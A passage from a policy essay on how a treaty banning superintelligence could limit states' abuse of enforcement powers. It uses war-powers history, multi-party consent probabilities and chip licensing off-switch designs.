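Scher and colleagues favor the small council because the United States and China hold most of the power over AI, and because an agreement with fewer decision-makers can change faster. They also expect other powerful states to join the council eventually. The United States and China may be unwilling to sign a treaty that creates the website's council, and a treaty without them would restrain nobody.

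Even a finding against the attacker has limited effect. The council can demand more monitoring of the offender's AI or make the offender give up hardware, which would hurt. It can also call for sanctions and recommend Protective Actions. None of these measures compensates the bombed country or returns a captured president.

### The Caribbean campaign under Article XII

Suppose a treaty banned drug smuggling as the draft bans superintelligence, with the same Article XII, and the United States and Venezuela had both joined.

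A breach of the evidence clause would have been hard to prove. According to Task & Purpose, American intelligence had linked the boats to a designated terrorist organisation. The same government gathered the evidence, designated the organisation and decided that the evidence tied the boats to it. Roll Call's *Congress inches toward reclaiming war powers with AUMF repeals* (2025) quotes a critic's parody of the reasoning: they are terrorists "because we said they're terrorists".

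The last-resort clause would have done little better. The United States had imposed sanctions on Venezuela for years, so it had tried other measures first. The Coast Guard was still arresting smugglers, which suggests that killing them was unnecessary, but Rubio said arrests don't work, and a council would have had to decide whether to believe him. The second strike on the first boat is much easier to judge. The two survivors clinging to wreckage would not have delivered any cocaine, so killing them could not have been necessary.

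The tanker blockade was the clearest breach of the purpose clause, because Trump's public terms for lifting it were about oil and land, which made the forbidden motive explicit. The capture of Maduro is harder to judge, because officials called it an arrest and left the rest of the Venezuelan government in office.

The government also never published anything like the required statement. Officials announced individual strikes, but the mission statement is secret and they set no condition that would end the campaign. They would have argued that security did not yet permit publication. The duty to stop would never have applied to the boat strikes, because smuggling never ended. A ban on superintelligence could have the same problem if a coalition defined the threat as a country's whole AI industry instead of one cluster.

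An advantage of the procedure is its speed. Venezuela could have complained on 3 September 2025, the day after the first strike, and the United States would have owed it an explanation by 8 September, almost four months before the raid on Caracas and eight months before the inspector general's first report.

The outcome would have depended on the version. On the paper's council, the United States could have refused to find itself guilty. China could have publicized the refusal, which would have embarrassed Washington but probably done little more. On the website's council, a majority could have condemned the blockade in December, before the raid, and then called for sanctions, though probably few countries would have imposed them on the United States for Venezuela's sake. While the council deliberated, the promise against reprisals would have discouraged members from responses that would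 have been open to them without the treaty.

### Sixty words from 2001

Congress passed a narrow mandate, the *Authorization for Use of Military Force* (2001), three days after the attacks of 11 September. Its operative sentence, about sixty words long, lets the president use "all necessary and appropriate force" against the nations, organisations or persons he "determines" planned, authorised, committed or aided the attacks, or harboured those who did. The force is meant to prevent further terrorism against the United States by the same parties.

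The White House first asked for broader authority, which would have covered pre-empting any future terrorism or aggression against the United States, and Congress refused. But Congress let the president decide who was responsible for the September 11 attacks, and it set no expiry date or geographical limit on the use of force.

Government lawyers then extended the authorisation to groups that had joined al-Qaeda's fight, which they called "associated forces", a term that does not appear in the law. These included al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen and later al-Shabaab in Somalia. In 2014 the Obama administration applied the authorisation to the Islamic State, which al-Qaeda had disowned earlier that year. The lawyers reasoned that the group had grown out of al-Qaeda in Iraq, which pledged loyalty to Osama bin Laden in 2004, and that it was still covered after splitting from al-Qaeda.

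Savell (2021) found in *The 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force* that presidents had cited the authorization for operations in 22 countries. Aides in Trump's first term suggested it would cover strikes on Iran, according to The Washington Times (2025).

Dixon (2026) argues in *It's Time to Repeal the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force* that successive administrations stretched the law beyond any reasonable interpretation. That is hard to dispute for the groups targeted later. The Washington Times quotes Representative Thomas Massie, who wants to repeal the law, as saying that some of its targets did not exist in 2001. The expansion looks more like function creep, with each new group linked to the one before, and there is little sign that the law was mostly a pretext. The presidents who stretched it generally did want to stop terrorists, and Congress kept funding the operations.

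An AI mandate could expand in the same way. A coalition might act first against a rogue cluster, then against the company that sold it cooling equipment, and finally against a university in another country that trained its engineers.

The authorisation may also matter less than its critics think. Goldsmith (2026), in *The 25th Anniversary of the 2001 AUMF*, considers it not terribly important today, and government reporting supports him. The White House's *Use of Military Force and Related National Security Operations* (2026) attributes the use of force in Iran, Iraq, Nigeria, Somalia, Syria, Yemen, the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific to the president's powers under the Constitution. It lists no change in the scope of the 2001 law, which presidents no longer need to stretch when they can rely on their constitutional powers instead.

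The most serious problem with any purpose clause is probably that it restrains only a government that needs the mandate. Article XII rests on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, so a member whose attack failed the article's tests could still claim self-defence on its own account, and would lose only the promise against reprisals. Members could prevent this by agreeing never to attack AI facilities on any other legal ground, but that would be a large concession, and great powers would probably refuse.

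### Brazil's proposal after Libya

In September 2011 Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, told the UN General Assembly that people spoke a great deal about the responsibility to protect and very little about responsibility while protecting. The responsibility to protect is the doctrine that other states should act, if necessary by force, when a government fails to protect its people from mass atrocities. That November, just after the Libyan war ended, Brazil circulated a note explaining what it meant by responsibility while protecting.

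Much of Brazil's note resembles Article XII. Under the note, states should exhaust peaceful means before using force, and force should stay within the letter and spirit of its mandate, cause as little violence as possible, and never do more harm than it was meant to prevent. But Brazil also wanted the Security Council to approve force beforehand and to monitor how states interpreted the mandate during the operation. Article XII does not require anyone to approve an attack in advance, or the council to monitor one as it happens.

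Monitoring would have been useful in Libya. By April 2011 the advance on Benghazi had stopped, and the Security Council could have asked France, Britain and the United States to explain how bombing their current targets protected civilians. The three governments could have blocked any formal conclusion, but they would have had to answer in front of countries whose support they wanted.

Western diplomats objected that trying every peaceful option in turn takes time that people facing a massacre don't have, and that commanders cannot run an air campaign with a committee watching each decision. The first objection is even stronger for superintelligence, if a training run can finish before negotiations end. The second is less convincing, because a council can ask for a weekly account of the targets without choosing them.

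Brazil had largely stopped pressing the proposal by 2013. The Security Council never adopted the proposed monitoring procedures, and the states with the aircraft had little reason to accept them.

### Expiry dates

The 2002 authorisation for war in Iraq had no expiry date, and its later use is a good argument for including one. FCNL (2025), a Quaker lobbying group, notes that Congress passed it to defend the United States against the threat from Iraq and to enforce Security Council resolutions, based on claims about weapons that turned out not to exist. It remained in force for nearly two decades after Saddam Hussein's death. JURIST's *US Senate votes to repeal Iraq military authorizations* (2025) reports that the Obama administration cited it as an alternative basis for fighting the Islamic State in 2014, and that the Trump administration used it in 2020 to help justify killing the Iranian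 general Qassim Soleimani.

Congress repealed the 2002 Iraq authorisation in December 2025, according to the National Constitution Center. TRT World's *US Senate unanimously endorses repeal of 2002 Iraq invasion authorisation* reports that the Senate's vote that October lasted only a few seconds and drew no objections. The law had survived for years, though nobody would defend it, because repealing it took effort. KSL's *Sen. Mike Lee spearheads effort to repeal the country's oldest military authorization* reports that legislators are still trying to repeal a 1957 authorisation meant to counter communist attacks in the Middle East.

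Two sections of the PATRIOT Act can be compared, one with an expiry date and one without. The National Security Agency used Section 215, on business records, which had an expiry date, to collect the phone records of most Americans. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, revealed this in 2013. Congress did not pass a law to end the bulk collection until June 2015, when the section was expiring and a court had just ruled that it did not permit the programme. Section 213, on secret searches, had no expiry date, and agents still use it mainly for drug cases. Snowden's leak explains some of the difference, but the expiry date forced Congress to vote, two years after the leak.

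Expiry dates have done much less to stop wars. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 gives the president 60 days to fight without approval from Congress, plus 30 to withdraw. President Clinton bombed Serbia for 78 days over Kosovo, and his lawyers argued that Congress had approved the campaign by funding it. President Obama's lawyers argued that the limit didn't apply to the bombing of Libya because it did not amount to "hostilities". Just Security rejects the Trump administration's theory about the war with Iran, describing it as the latest attempt to get around the limit.

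The phone programme ended partly because the agency relied on others to run it, needing court orders to make phone companies hand over their records, and it could not get those orders once the law had changed. A president who decides that the legal time limit on a military action has not started can keep bombing without anyone else's approval. An expiry date in an AI treaty would therefore probably work better for inspections and chip licences than for air strikes.

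An expiry date can also end a force that is doing its job. From 1995, a small UN mission in Macedonia helped keep the Yugoslav wars from spreading there. In February 1999, weeks after Macedonia recognised Taiwan, China vetoed the mission's renewal. The dispute over Taiwan was a poor reason to end the mission. Fighting broke out in Macedonia two years later, though the mission might not have prevented it even if it had stayed.

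### Reports and courts

Reporting duties seldom stop an operation, but they help outsiders notice one. Savell complains of a lack of transparency, but researchers can trace the spread of the 2001 authorisation largely because presidents must report hostilities to Congress. More recently, according to a listing on Just Security's *AUMF* page, the lawyer Brian Finucane studied one of Trump's war powers reports and asked whether the campaign against drug boats had moved on to land targets in Ecuador. Article XII's public statements would similarly give other governments something to compare with the bomb damage.

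Courts have been most useful when the government was holding a prisoner. In 2006 the Supreme Court ruled that the 2001 authorisation did not permit the military commissions that President Bush had set up at Guantánamo Bay, so Bush had to go to Congress for a new law. Judges have been far less willing to rule on whether a war is legal. In 2016 Nathan Smith, an army captain serving in the campaign against the Islamic State, asked a federal court whether the 2001 authorisation covered the campaign. The judge dismissed the case, finding that Smith had no standing to sue and that the question belonged to Congress and the president.

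The draft treaty has no court. Scher and colleagues modelled its complaints procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention but left out the provision that encourages members to take disputes to the International Court of Justice. Adding that provision would help smaller members, since the accused state could not veto a judgment, though it might not obey one. In 1986 the court ruled that the United States had broken international law by mining Nicaragua's harbours and arming rebels there, and that it owed compensation. The United States, which had already withdrawn from the case, vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. In 1991 a new Nicaraguan government, friendlier to Washington, dropped the claim.

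## Limits from requiring several states to consent

A written limit on force does little when the government using the force also interprets the limit. One remedy is to prevent any government from using the force alone. Under multi-party consent, a force or device cannot act until a set number of separate parties approve.

Requiring many states to consent can block needed actions as well as diversions. Suppose five states vote independently on each proposed use of a force. Each state approves a needed action with probability 0.9, since even an honest state may doubt the evidence. Each approves a diversion with probability 0.2, perhaps because someone has deceived it or promised it a reward such as a share of oil.

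If one approval is enough, a diverted action fails only when all five states refuse, so it passes with probability 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. If all five must approve, it passes with probability 0.2^5, or 0.03%. For any threshold k, the chance of passing is the sum, over every j from k to 5, of

C(5, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(5 − j)

where p is each state's chance of approving and C(5, j) is the number of ways to pick j states out of five.

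| Approvals required | Needed action passes | Diverted action passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.999% | 67% |
| 2 | 99.95% | 26% |
| 3 | 99% | 6% |
| 4 | 92% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 59% | 0.03% |

Whether requiring three states to consent is a good compromise depends on how bad each mistake is and how often each kind of proposal comes up. Lowering the threshold from four to three allows about 7 more of every 100 needed actions and about 5 more of every 100 proposed diversions. If proposals for diversion are 20 times as common as real emergencies, three is better than four only when missing an emergency is at least 14 times as bad as a diversion. Two is better than three only when missing an emergency is at least about 500 times as bad. Someone who thinks one missed cluster could kill everybody will accept that ratio, so the people most worried about superintelligence have a reason to want the weakest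 consent rule.

### Allies vote together

The least realistic assumption in the example is that the states decide independently. If three of the five states are allies who always vote the same way, and three approvals are enough, their vote decides the outcome. A diverted action then passes 20% of the time instead of 6%, and a needed one passes 90% of the time instead of 99%.

The risk is greater if one of the allies proposes the diversion, because the other two will follow and it will always pass. Requiring four approvals would force them to win over at least one outsider, and they would succeed 36% of the time. Requiring five would lower that to 4%. Designers should therefore count blocs rather than countries, and require more approvals than the largest bloc has members.

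Governments also pressure one another over votes. In November 1990 Yemen voted in the UN Security Council against authorising war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. The United States then cut most of its aid to Yemen, and other small states presumably noticed.

If all five states must approve an attack, an attack on one of them will never pass, because the suspect will vote against it. If only three must approve, the other four would still approve a needed attack 95% of the time. Whether a suspect should have a veto was one of the main disputes in the first serious attempt to put a dangerous technology under international control.

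### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946, Bernard Baruch, representing the United States, proposed to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission an Atomic Development Authority that would control nuclear production and research everywhere and have the right to inspect (Baruch 1946, *The Baruch Plan*). States that broke the rules would be punished, and the five permanent members of the Security Council would lose the power to veto that punishment. *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, a message home from Australia's foreign minister, quotes Baruch's demand that there be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

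The logic is hard to fault, since a ban would do little if it exempted the states most able to break it. But Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates were privately calling the veto clause "unrealistic". According to a telegram from the American ambassador in Moscow, Smith (1946), the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, responded within days with a plan to prohibit atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, all of which belonged to the United States.

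Gromyko rejected Baruch's plan on 24 July. Nuremberg.Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) explains that the new authority would have decided by majority vote, and that the United States could count on the majority. In the voting example's terms, the Soviet Union was a lone state facing a bloc bigger than the threshold. The Commission's vote on 31 December supported the Soviet objection, as ten members voted in favour and only the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

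The veto was one of several obstacles. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that the United States wanted controls in place before it gave up any bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* notes that Stalin and his foreign minister did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or desirable, and Soviet scientists were already building a bomb. The plan's failure therefore doesn't prove that great powers will always refuse to accept punishments they cannot veto.

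Dean Acheson, who had overseen an earlier version of the plan, thought the clause was useless as well as provocative. In his view, the only real punishment for a great power was war, and governments would decide for themselves whether to go to war, whatever the voting rule.

The Korean War soon gave the Soviet objection some support. In June 1950 the Soviet Union was boycotting the Security Council, so it could not veto a resolution asking members to help South Korea repel the North's invasion. By October they had driven the North's army back. The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, then voted 47 to 5 for a resolution that the United States took as permission to advance into the North and unify the country. China entered the war within weeks. The advance was not a diversion, because the Assembly had voted openly, but it shows how easily a friendly majority can turn a limited war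 into a much larger one.

### An army for the Security Council

The UN's founders planned a pooled force of troops provided by states under Article 43 of the Charter. The Military Staff Committee, made up of the military chiefs of the Security Council's permanent members or their representatives, was to work out the details.

The UN Military Staff Committee reported in the spring of 1947 with 25 of its 41 draft articles agreed. Disagreements over the rest reflected the same suspicions as the dispute over the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union wanted the five powers to contribute equal forces of the same kinds. The others wanted contributions of comparable value, which would have let the United States supply most of the ships and aircraft. The Soviet Union also wanted troops to stay in their own countries until needed and return within 30 to 90 days of finishing a job, while the others wanted to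 be able to keep them at bases abroad. The United States suggested a force with 20 army divisions, and the Soviet Union suggested 12.

Arguing over contributions, bases and withdrawals made sense if the worry was diversion. A mostly American fleet with bases around the world would have been useful to the United States for many purposes, with or without a UN mandate. Equal contributions and quick withdrawals would have made the force less useful for other ends, but also slower and weaker.

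According to the United Nations' record, the Council discussed the report that June and July but could not agree on the article about the permanent members' contributions, and it never reached the other disputed articles. A 1948 New Zealand government report, held in the National Library of New Zealand, lists the size of the contributions and the location of the forces among the points still unsettled. No state has ever concluded an Article 43 agreement.

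The Council instead authorises governments to use their own forces, which leaves its other members with much less control because they consent only once, at the start. The 1990 resolution on Kuwait had no expiry date, and in 2003 the United States and Britain cited it as part of their legal case for invading Iraq, after failing to get a new resolution. Ending an authorisation early takes another vote, which the states doing the fighting can veto if they are permanent members. A better arrangement would require continuing consent, so that the force stopped automatically when the other states withdrew it. Nobody has found a way to make an army stop automatically, but engineers may be able to do this with computer chips.

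### Chips that need a licence

A chip's owner controls what reaches it and could unplug the cable to block a stop signal from a treaty body. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) therefore argues that the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch is to use a licence that expires, so that the chip stops unless someone keeps renewing it.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, sets out a detailed design. Each chip would contain thousands of tiny circuits called security blocks, and each block would go through the same steps:

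1. The block generates a long random number and sends it, through the chip's owner, to whoever issues licences.
2. The issuer signs the number with a secret key.
3. The block checks the signature against a matching public key, which the manufacturer has built permanently into the circuit.
4. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. Every operation it permits uses up one unit of the allowance.
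6. At zero, the block stops doing some small job that the chip needs, such as addition or passing data along.

The random number prevents an owner from reusing an old licence, because each new request contains a new number. The chip holds no secret for a thief to extract, since a public key can check signatures but can't make them. Somebody with the chip in a laboratory would have to disable most of the blocks without breaking the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100.

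A flaw in the blocks could shut down chips in lawful use. A cut cable could do the same, so Petrie suggests licences that last for days. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, thinks 40,000 transistors is a tight budget once designers add protection against electrical tampering.

A licence can also expire after a set amount of computation instead of a set time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes chips that have a fixed budget of arithmetic operations and need authorization for more once they use it up. This suits a ban on large training runs, because a forbidden run would exhaust its budget quickly, while a hospital running a small model might use its budget slowly.

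### Who signs

The owner of a chip licensing system can punish any country that depends on the chips by withholding licences, so the rule about whose signature a licence needs matters more than the chip's circuitry. Aarne and Petrie propose that a licence from any one of several major states should be enough to keep a chip running. A chip would then shut down only if all of those states refused.

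In the voting example, suppose each of five licensing states independently refuses a licence with probability 0.9 when a shutdown is needed and 0.2 when someone wants it for another end. If one signature is enough to run the chip, a shutdown requires all five states to refuse, which happens in 59% of the needed cases and 0.03% of the diverted ones. If the chip needed all five signatures, a single refusal would stop it, and 67% of the diverted shutdowns would succeed. Requiring more signatures to run a chip therefore makes it easier to shut down, whereas requiring more states to consent to an air strike makes the strike harder to launch.

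The any-one rule protects Brazil or Japan fairly well, but it is useless against the licensing states. If China were one of them, it could sign for every chip in China, including those training a forbidden model. One possible fix is to ignore a state's signature on chips in its own territory. With five licensing states, the other four would then all have to refuse to sign, which would happen in 66% of the needed cases and 0.16% of the diverted ones. This fix would require a trustworthy way to determine each chip's location, and a state's ally could still sign for its chips.

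Aarne and Petrie also consider mutual off-switches, with which each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI computing. The switches would mainly help countries that are behind in AI bargain with those ahead to slow down or share their technology, and Aarne and Petrie don't expect them to be used regularly. Using a switch would be less destructive than bombing, but a demand for another country's technology may have little to do with safety, so some of the bargaining would be diversion unless the mandate allowed it.

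A switch available to any bloc could also be used for blackmail. Aarne and Petrie worry that a state could secretly bypass the controls on its own chips and then refuse to approve anyone else's. They suggest that, where chips enforce shared rules, changing the rules should require every major state's signature, while a majority could extend the existing rules when the states disagree. With only three blocs, two could still act together against the third. If one signature were enough for an extension, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules while quietly extending the old ones for its own data centres.

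### A guaranteed minimum

Another protection is to guarantee an amount of computation that no authority can take away. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could always run anything in a small enough cluster with slow enough connections to the outside. Chips could also keep running any program that the authorities had previously approved, such as a model they had confirmed to be safe. This would leave hospitals running, so the power to restrict chips would be of little use for coercion, as with a switch that only slows the connections between chips. The main weakness is that many small clusters can add up to a large one. Ansari cites startups that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) across several continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by current standards, but the methods are improving.

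Better algorithms would also make a fixed allowance more dangerous each year. If the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three a year, as a source cited by Scher and colleagues estimates, the same allowance would be equivalent to 243 times as much computation after five years. Designers could let the states lower the allowance by agreement, but then it would no longer be guaranteed. Guaranteeing approved programs is probably better than guaranteeing an allowance, because a model that can only be run unchanged can't be used for a larger training run. Aarne and Petrie warn that either kind of guarantee would be hard to build into early versions.

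### What exists in December 2026

The tools that companies and governments have so far built for finding chips are under one government's authority. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software covers more than 100,000 of its data-centre processors. On 30 November the company said it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use the software, so that the US Commerce Department can check where their chips are.

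Congress is about to go further with the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking or counting advanced chips sent abroad. Eastland reported on 4 December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) notes that the Act would let officials locate a smuggled chip but not disable it. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who has designed chips, plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require advanced processors to verify a licence before connecting. Reuters earlier described his plan to stop unlicensed chips from starting up at all.

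In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia says its processors have no kill switches and never should, because a built-in control would be a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. It gives the example of the Clipper chip, a 1993 American encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. Nvidia is not neutral, since it wants to sell chips abroad. Its argument is strong against a switch with one secret key and weaker against one whose key is split among several countries, as Petrie recommends, though a flaw in the circuit itself would be dangerous in both cases.

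In an April 2026 survey of 20 such mechanisms, Ansari rates chip off-switches as plausible but still in need of research, and shared control of training runs, where several parties must sign before a run begins, as speculative. Nobody has built a prototype of shared control or settled what should happen when a party doesn't reply. For the related idea of counting a chip's operations in hardware, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for enough of the new chips to spread. If off-switches took as long and work began today, they would be widespread between 2032 and 2034.

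Location tracking and licensing controlled by one government will therefore probably arrive years before shared control. Requiring more signatures later would mean asking that government to give up a power it already had. Under Petrie's design, the factory sets the public keys permanently, so a coalition that wants multi-party consent should insist on it before the chips are made.

### Giving each state its own switch

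Some proposals try to prevent abuse by spreading power among states instead of pooling it. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues expect, spreads it furthest, because each great power decides for itself when to act. In the voting example, this is the same as requiring only one state's consent, which means needed actions nearly always happen but diverted ones happen 67% of the time. Fear of retaliation would reduce both figures, but it would do little to protect a country that cannot retaliate.

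The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal, combines a shared institution with separate national powers. An international organisation would gather most of the world's advanced AI chips into a few closely watched sites and develop AI there. It could punish a member by cutting off its access to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to the chips, with each step needing more votes than the last. The member states would hold their own off-switches, which a minority of perhaps 30% could use together. In extreme cases a single state could bomb a site, so the organisation would build the sites far from cities.

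The threshold is set low, at 30%, to stop a majority from protecting a dangerous project and to stop the organisation from becoming tyrannical. Its effect on diversion depends on how many members there are and whether they decide independently. With five members, 30% rounds up to two, and diverted shutdowns pass 26% of the time. With 50 independent members, the threshold is 15, and diverted shutdowns pass about 6% of the time, because so many members are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance. But members would not be independent. In an organisation of 100 countries, for example, the 32 members of NATO could switch off any country's chips without the consent of the other 68.

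A wrongful shutdown is easier to undo than a wrongful air strike, so a low threshold for consent makes more sense for shutdowns than for strikes. Yet the strategy lets a state use the most destructive power without anyone else's consent, because an organisation under somebody's control might block any vote against itself. That danger is real, but a state could also claim such a takeover as a pretext. The strategy would also have states threaten intervention to press others into joining, before those others had agreed to any of its rules.

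### Bombers do not need a licence

The Thor missile is a good precedent for weapons that need two governments to fire them. From 1959 to 1963 Britain hosted 60 of these American missiles, armed with nuclear warheads. British crews operated them, but launching one took two keys, one held by a British officer and the other by an American. Neither government could have fired a Thor without the other's consent unless it seized the other's key.

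Both governments also had nuclear bombers that needed no key from the other, so each could veto a Thor launch but not the use of its ally's other forces. A consent requirement can block only weapons that cannot work without consent, and national air forces can operate without it. If a treaty created missiles that needed codes from five capitals, a government that failed to get the codes could still send its own aircraft. Council votes have the same limit. The draft superintelligence treaty lets members attack before any vote, and a rule requiring a vote first would still depend on pilots refusing their own government's orders to fly without one. After the intervention in Libya, Russia could veto new Security Council mandates for Syria, but it had no veto over American bombers, which began striking the Islamic State there in 2014 without a Council resolution.

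Consent is more useful for the powers that a treaty would add, such as a global chip registry and a working off-switch. Engineers could build both so that no single government could use either one. The states could encrypt the registry and split the key, so that several of them had to agree before anyone could see where a country's chips were. But anyone who then read the list could copy it. The switch would be easier to control because each use would need new signatures. Countries that make their own chips could leave out the security blocks, so inspectors would still have to check the factories.

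## Limits from allies, legislatures, soldiers and suppliers

A government can send out a bomber without another government's permission, but it still needs a target, a crew and money. Allies can withhold intelligence, legislators can withhold consent or funds, soldiers can disobey, and companies can refuse to sell. These limits already exist, so no treaty has to create them. They are weak because a government can often find somebody else to help, as the United States did repeatedly in 2025 and 2026.

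### Allies who stop sharing

Drug patrols in the Caribbean rely on shared intelligence. Liaison officers from 19 countries work at an American centre in Key West, Florida, that tracks suspected smugglers. If an ally stops sharing what it knows about a boat, the boat becomes harder to find. Allies have a selfish reason to stop, because a state that knowingly helps another break international law can share responsibility for the breach.

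Isacson and Walsh recount that several NATO members limited their cooperation with the United States after the boat strikes began. British officials reportedly thought the strikes were illegal, and Britain paused some intelligence sharing in October 2025. Canada said it would keep helping the US Coast Guard but did not want its intelligence used for lethal strikes. The head of France's anti-narcotics police said no European country would send operational intelligence that could be used as the basis for a lethal strike. The Netherlands refused to let the United States use facilities on Aruba and Curaçao for the campaign, including a site the American military already had there.

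There is little sign that this reduced the killing. Rubio said in December 2025 that there had been no strike in the Caribbean for almost five weeks, but he attributed the pause to smugglers' fear, and at least seven Caribbean strikes followed. Most of the later attacks were in the eastern Pacific, where European allies with Caribbean islands probably had less help to offer. Other governments made up for some of the lost help. The Dominican Republic helped locate at least one of the boats and let American aircraft refuel at its airports. Trinidad and Tobago accepted a new American radar, and an airport in El Salvador hosted the type of gunship that almost certainly carried out some of the strikes.

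The allies also have trouble checking that the United States respects their conditions. They still send officers to Key West, and the general who oversees that centre also oversees the boat strikes. The centre's work and the strikes seem to be kept somewhat separate, but the details are secret.

Withholding intelligence from a force can make its strikes less accurate without making them less frequent. When the Coast Guard stopped suspected smugglers on their way to the United States in 2024 and 2025, about one boat in five had no contraband aboard. A military that accepts that error rate, or a worse one, can keep firing with poorer information.

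Allies can take the stronger step of refusing the use of their territory, though governments can often work around that too. In March 2003 Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish soil, so the United States invaded from Kuwait. Allies have more power when they supply something with no substitute. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. A coalition that relied on the Netherlands to keep those machines away from rogue buyers would have to take Dutch objections seriously.

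### Congress votes on Venezuela and Iran

Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, Congress can try to end a military operation in two ways. It can pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto; overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Or it can pass a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president. But in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case, that Congress cannot overrule the executive without giving the president a chance to veto. Presidents have since treated concurrent resolutions about war as nonbinding.

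The War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit is supposed to end military action without a vote in Congress, but it applies only to "hostilities". The limit for the American strikes on alleged smugglers' boats ran out on 3 November 2025. Shortly before then, according to Isacson and Walsh, the head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel told Congress that the strikes were not hostilities. An administration official explained that the law concerns operations that put American service members in danger, and people in speedboats cannot shoot back at drones. Yet the Office of Legal Counsel had justified the killings by saying that the United States was in an armed conflict with the smugglers' organisations.

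"Armed conflict" and "hostilities" are separate legal terms, so the two positions are just about compatible. Together they give a president the permission to kill that comes with a war, without the time limit. A missile attack on a foreign data centre would fit the same exception well, since the people firing could be a thousand kilometres away. Legislators who wanted to limit AI enforcement would do better to have the time limit start with any use of weapons abroad, regardless of who was in danger.

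Congress tried to restrict Trump in Venezuela soon after the capture of Maduro. Five Republican senators helped to advance a resolution in January 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *Trump Prevails in Halting Venezuela War Powers Measure in Senate* (2026) reports that Trump then made angry phone calls to them. Two of them switched sides. Republican leaders argued that no hostilities were under way, so the resolution had lost its special right to a vote, according to NOTUS's *Republicans Kill Venezuela War Powers Resolution Before Final Vote*. Vice President Vance broke the tie in their favour, according to the Washington Examiner's *Vance helps squash Venezuela war powers push in Senate* (2026).

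The effort had some effect. Todd Young, one of the two senators who switched, said he did so after Rubio gave him an assurance about seeking authorisation from Congress, according to The Washington Times (2026). A similar measure failed in the House on a tied vote. CBS News' *House votes down latest war powers resolution to block Trump* describes Republicans holding a two-minute vote open for more than 20 minutes until one of their members arrived to tie it.

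Opponents of the Iran war got further. In early June, four Republicans in the House joined the Democrats to pass a concurrent resolution directing Trump to withdraw American forces from hostilities with Iran (The Nation, *The House Voted to End the Iran War*). The Senate passed it on 23 June. It was the first such resolution to pass both chambers since the 1973 law created the procedure (The Standard, *Congress backed an Iran war powers resolution. Now what?*). The White House said it had "no significance" (ABC News, *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump*, 2026). Trump berated the Republican defectors over lunch the next day, and that night the Senate rejected a parallel measure (Reason, *The Senate's Failure To Rein in Trump on Iran*, 2026).

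The Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026) argued first that the resolution was an unconstitutional legislative veto under *Chadha*. It also argued that the hostilities had ended with a ceasefire on 7 April, so there were no forces to withdraw. But The Standard notes that attacks and a blockade of Iranian ports had continued past the 60-day deadline of 1 May. The statement also refers to an "ongoing international armed conflict with Iran", one paragraph after denying any present hostilities. Fifteen days later the United States resumed large-scale strikes.

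*How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One* (Finucane and Bridgeman, 2026) describes this as defiance of Congress. Demand Progress, a campaign group, argues that the resolution was legally binding because Congress wrote that part of the 1973 law specifically to give itself such a power. A court might agree, but someone would first have to show a right to sue, and it is unclear who could.

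Doubt about its legal force also reduces support for the procedure. Senator Thom Tillis had supported an earlier Iran measure but opposed one on 19 November, after his party's heavy losses in the midterm elections. CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate* quotes his reason: "it's just a statement from Congress. I've made that statement." The House had passed the same measure in September, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks Iran war powers resolution* (2026). Also in September, the Senate rejected a different House resolution, according to Scripps News' *Senate rejects war powers resolution aimed at rebuking Trump over Iran war*.

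| Date | Chamber | Subject | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October 2025 | Senate | Boat strikes | Failed | Isacson and Walsh |
| 17 December 2025 | House | Boat strikes | Failed | Isacson and Walsh |
| 14 January 2026 | Senate | Venezuela | Blocked, 51–50 | Washington Examiner |
| 22 January 2026 | House | Venezuela | Failed, 215–215 | CBS News |
| 3 June 2026 | House | Iran | Passed, 215–208 | The Nation |
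| 23 June 2026 | Senate | Iran, same measure | Passed, 50–48 | Reason |
| 24 June 2026 | Senate | Iran, parallel measure | Failed, 47–50 | Reason |
| September 2026 | House | Iran, new measure | Passed, 220–204 | Anews |
| 24 September 2026 | Senate | Iran, another House measure | Failed, 49–50 | Scripps News |
| 19 November 2026 | Senate | Iran, the House's new measure | Failed, 48–51 | CBS News |

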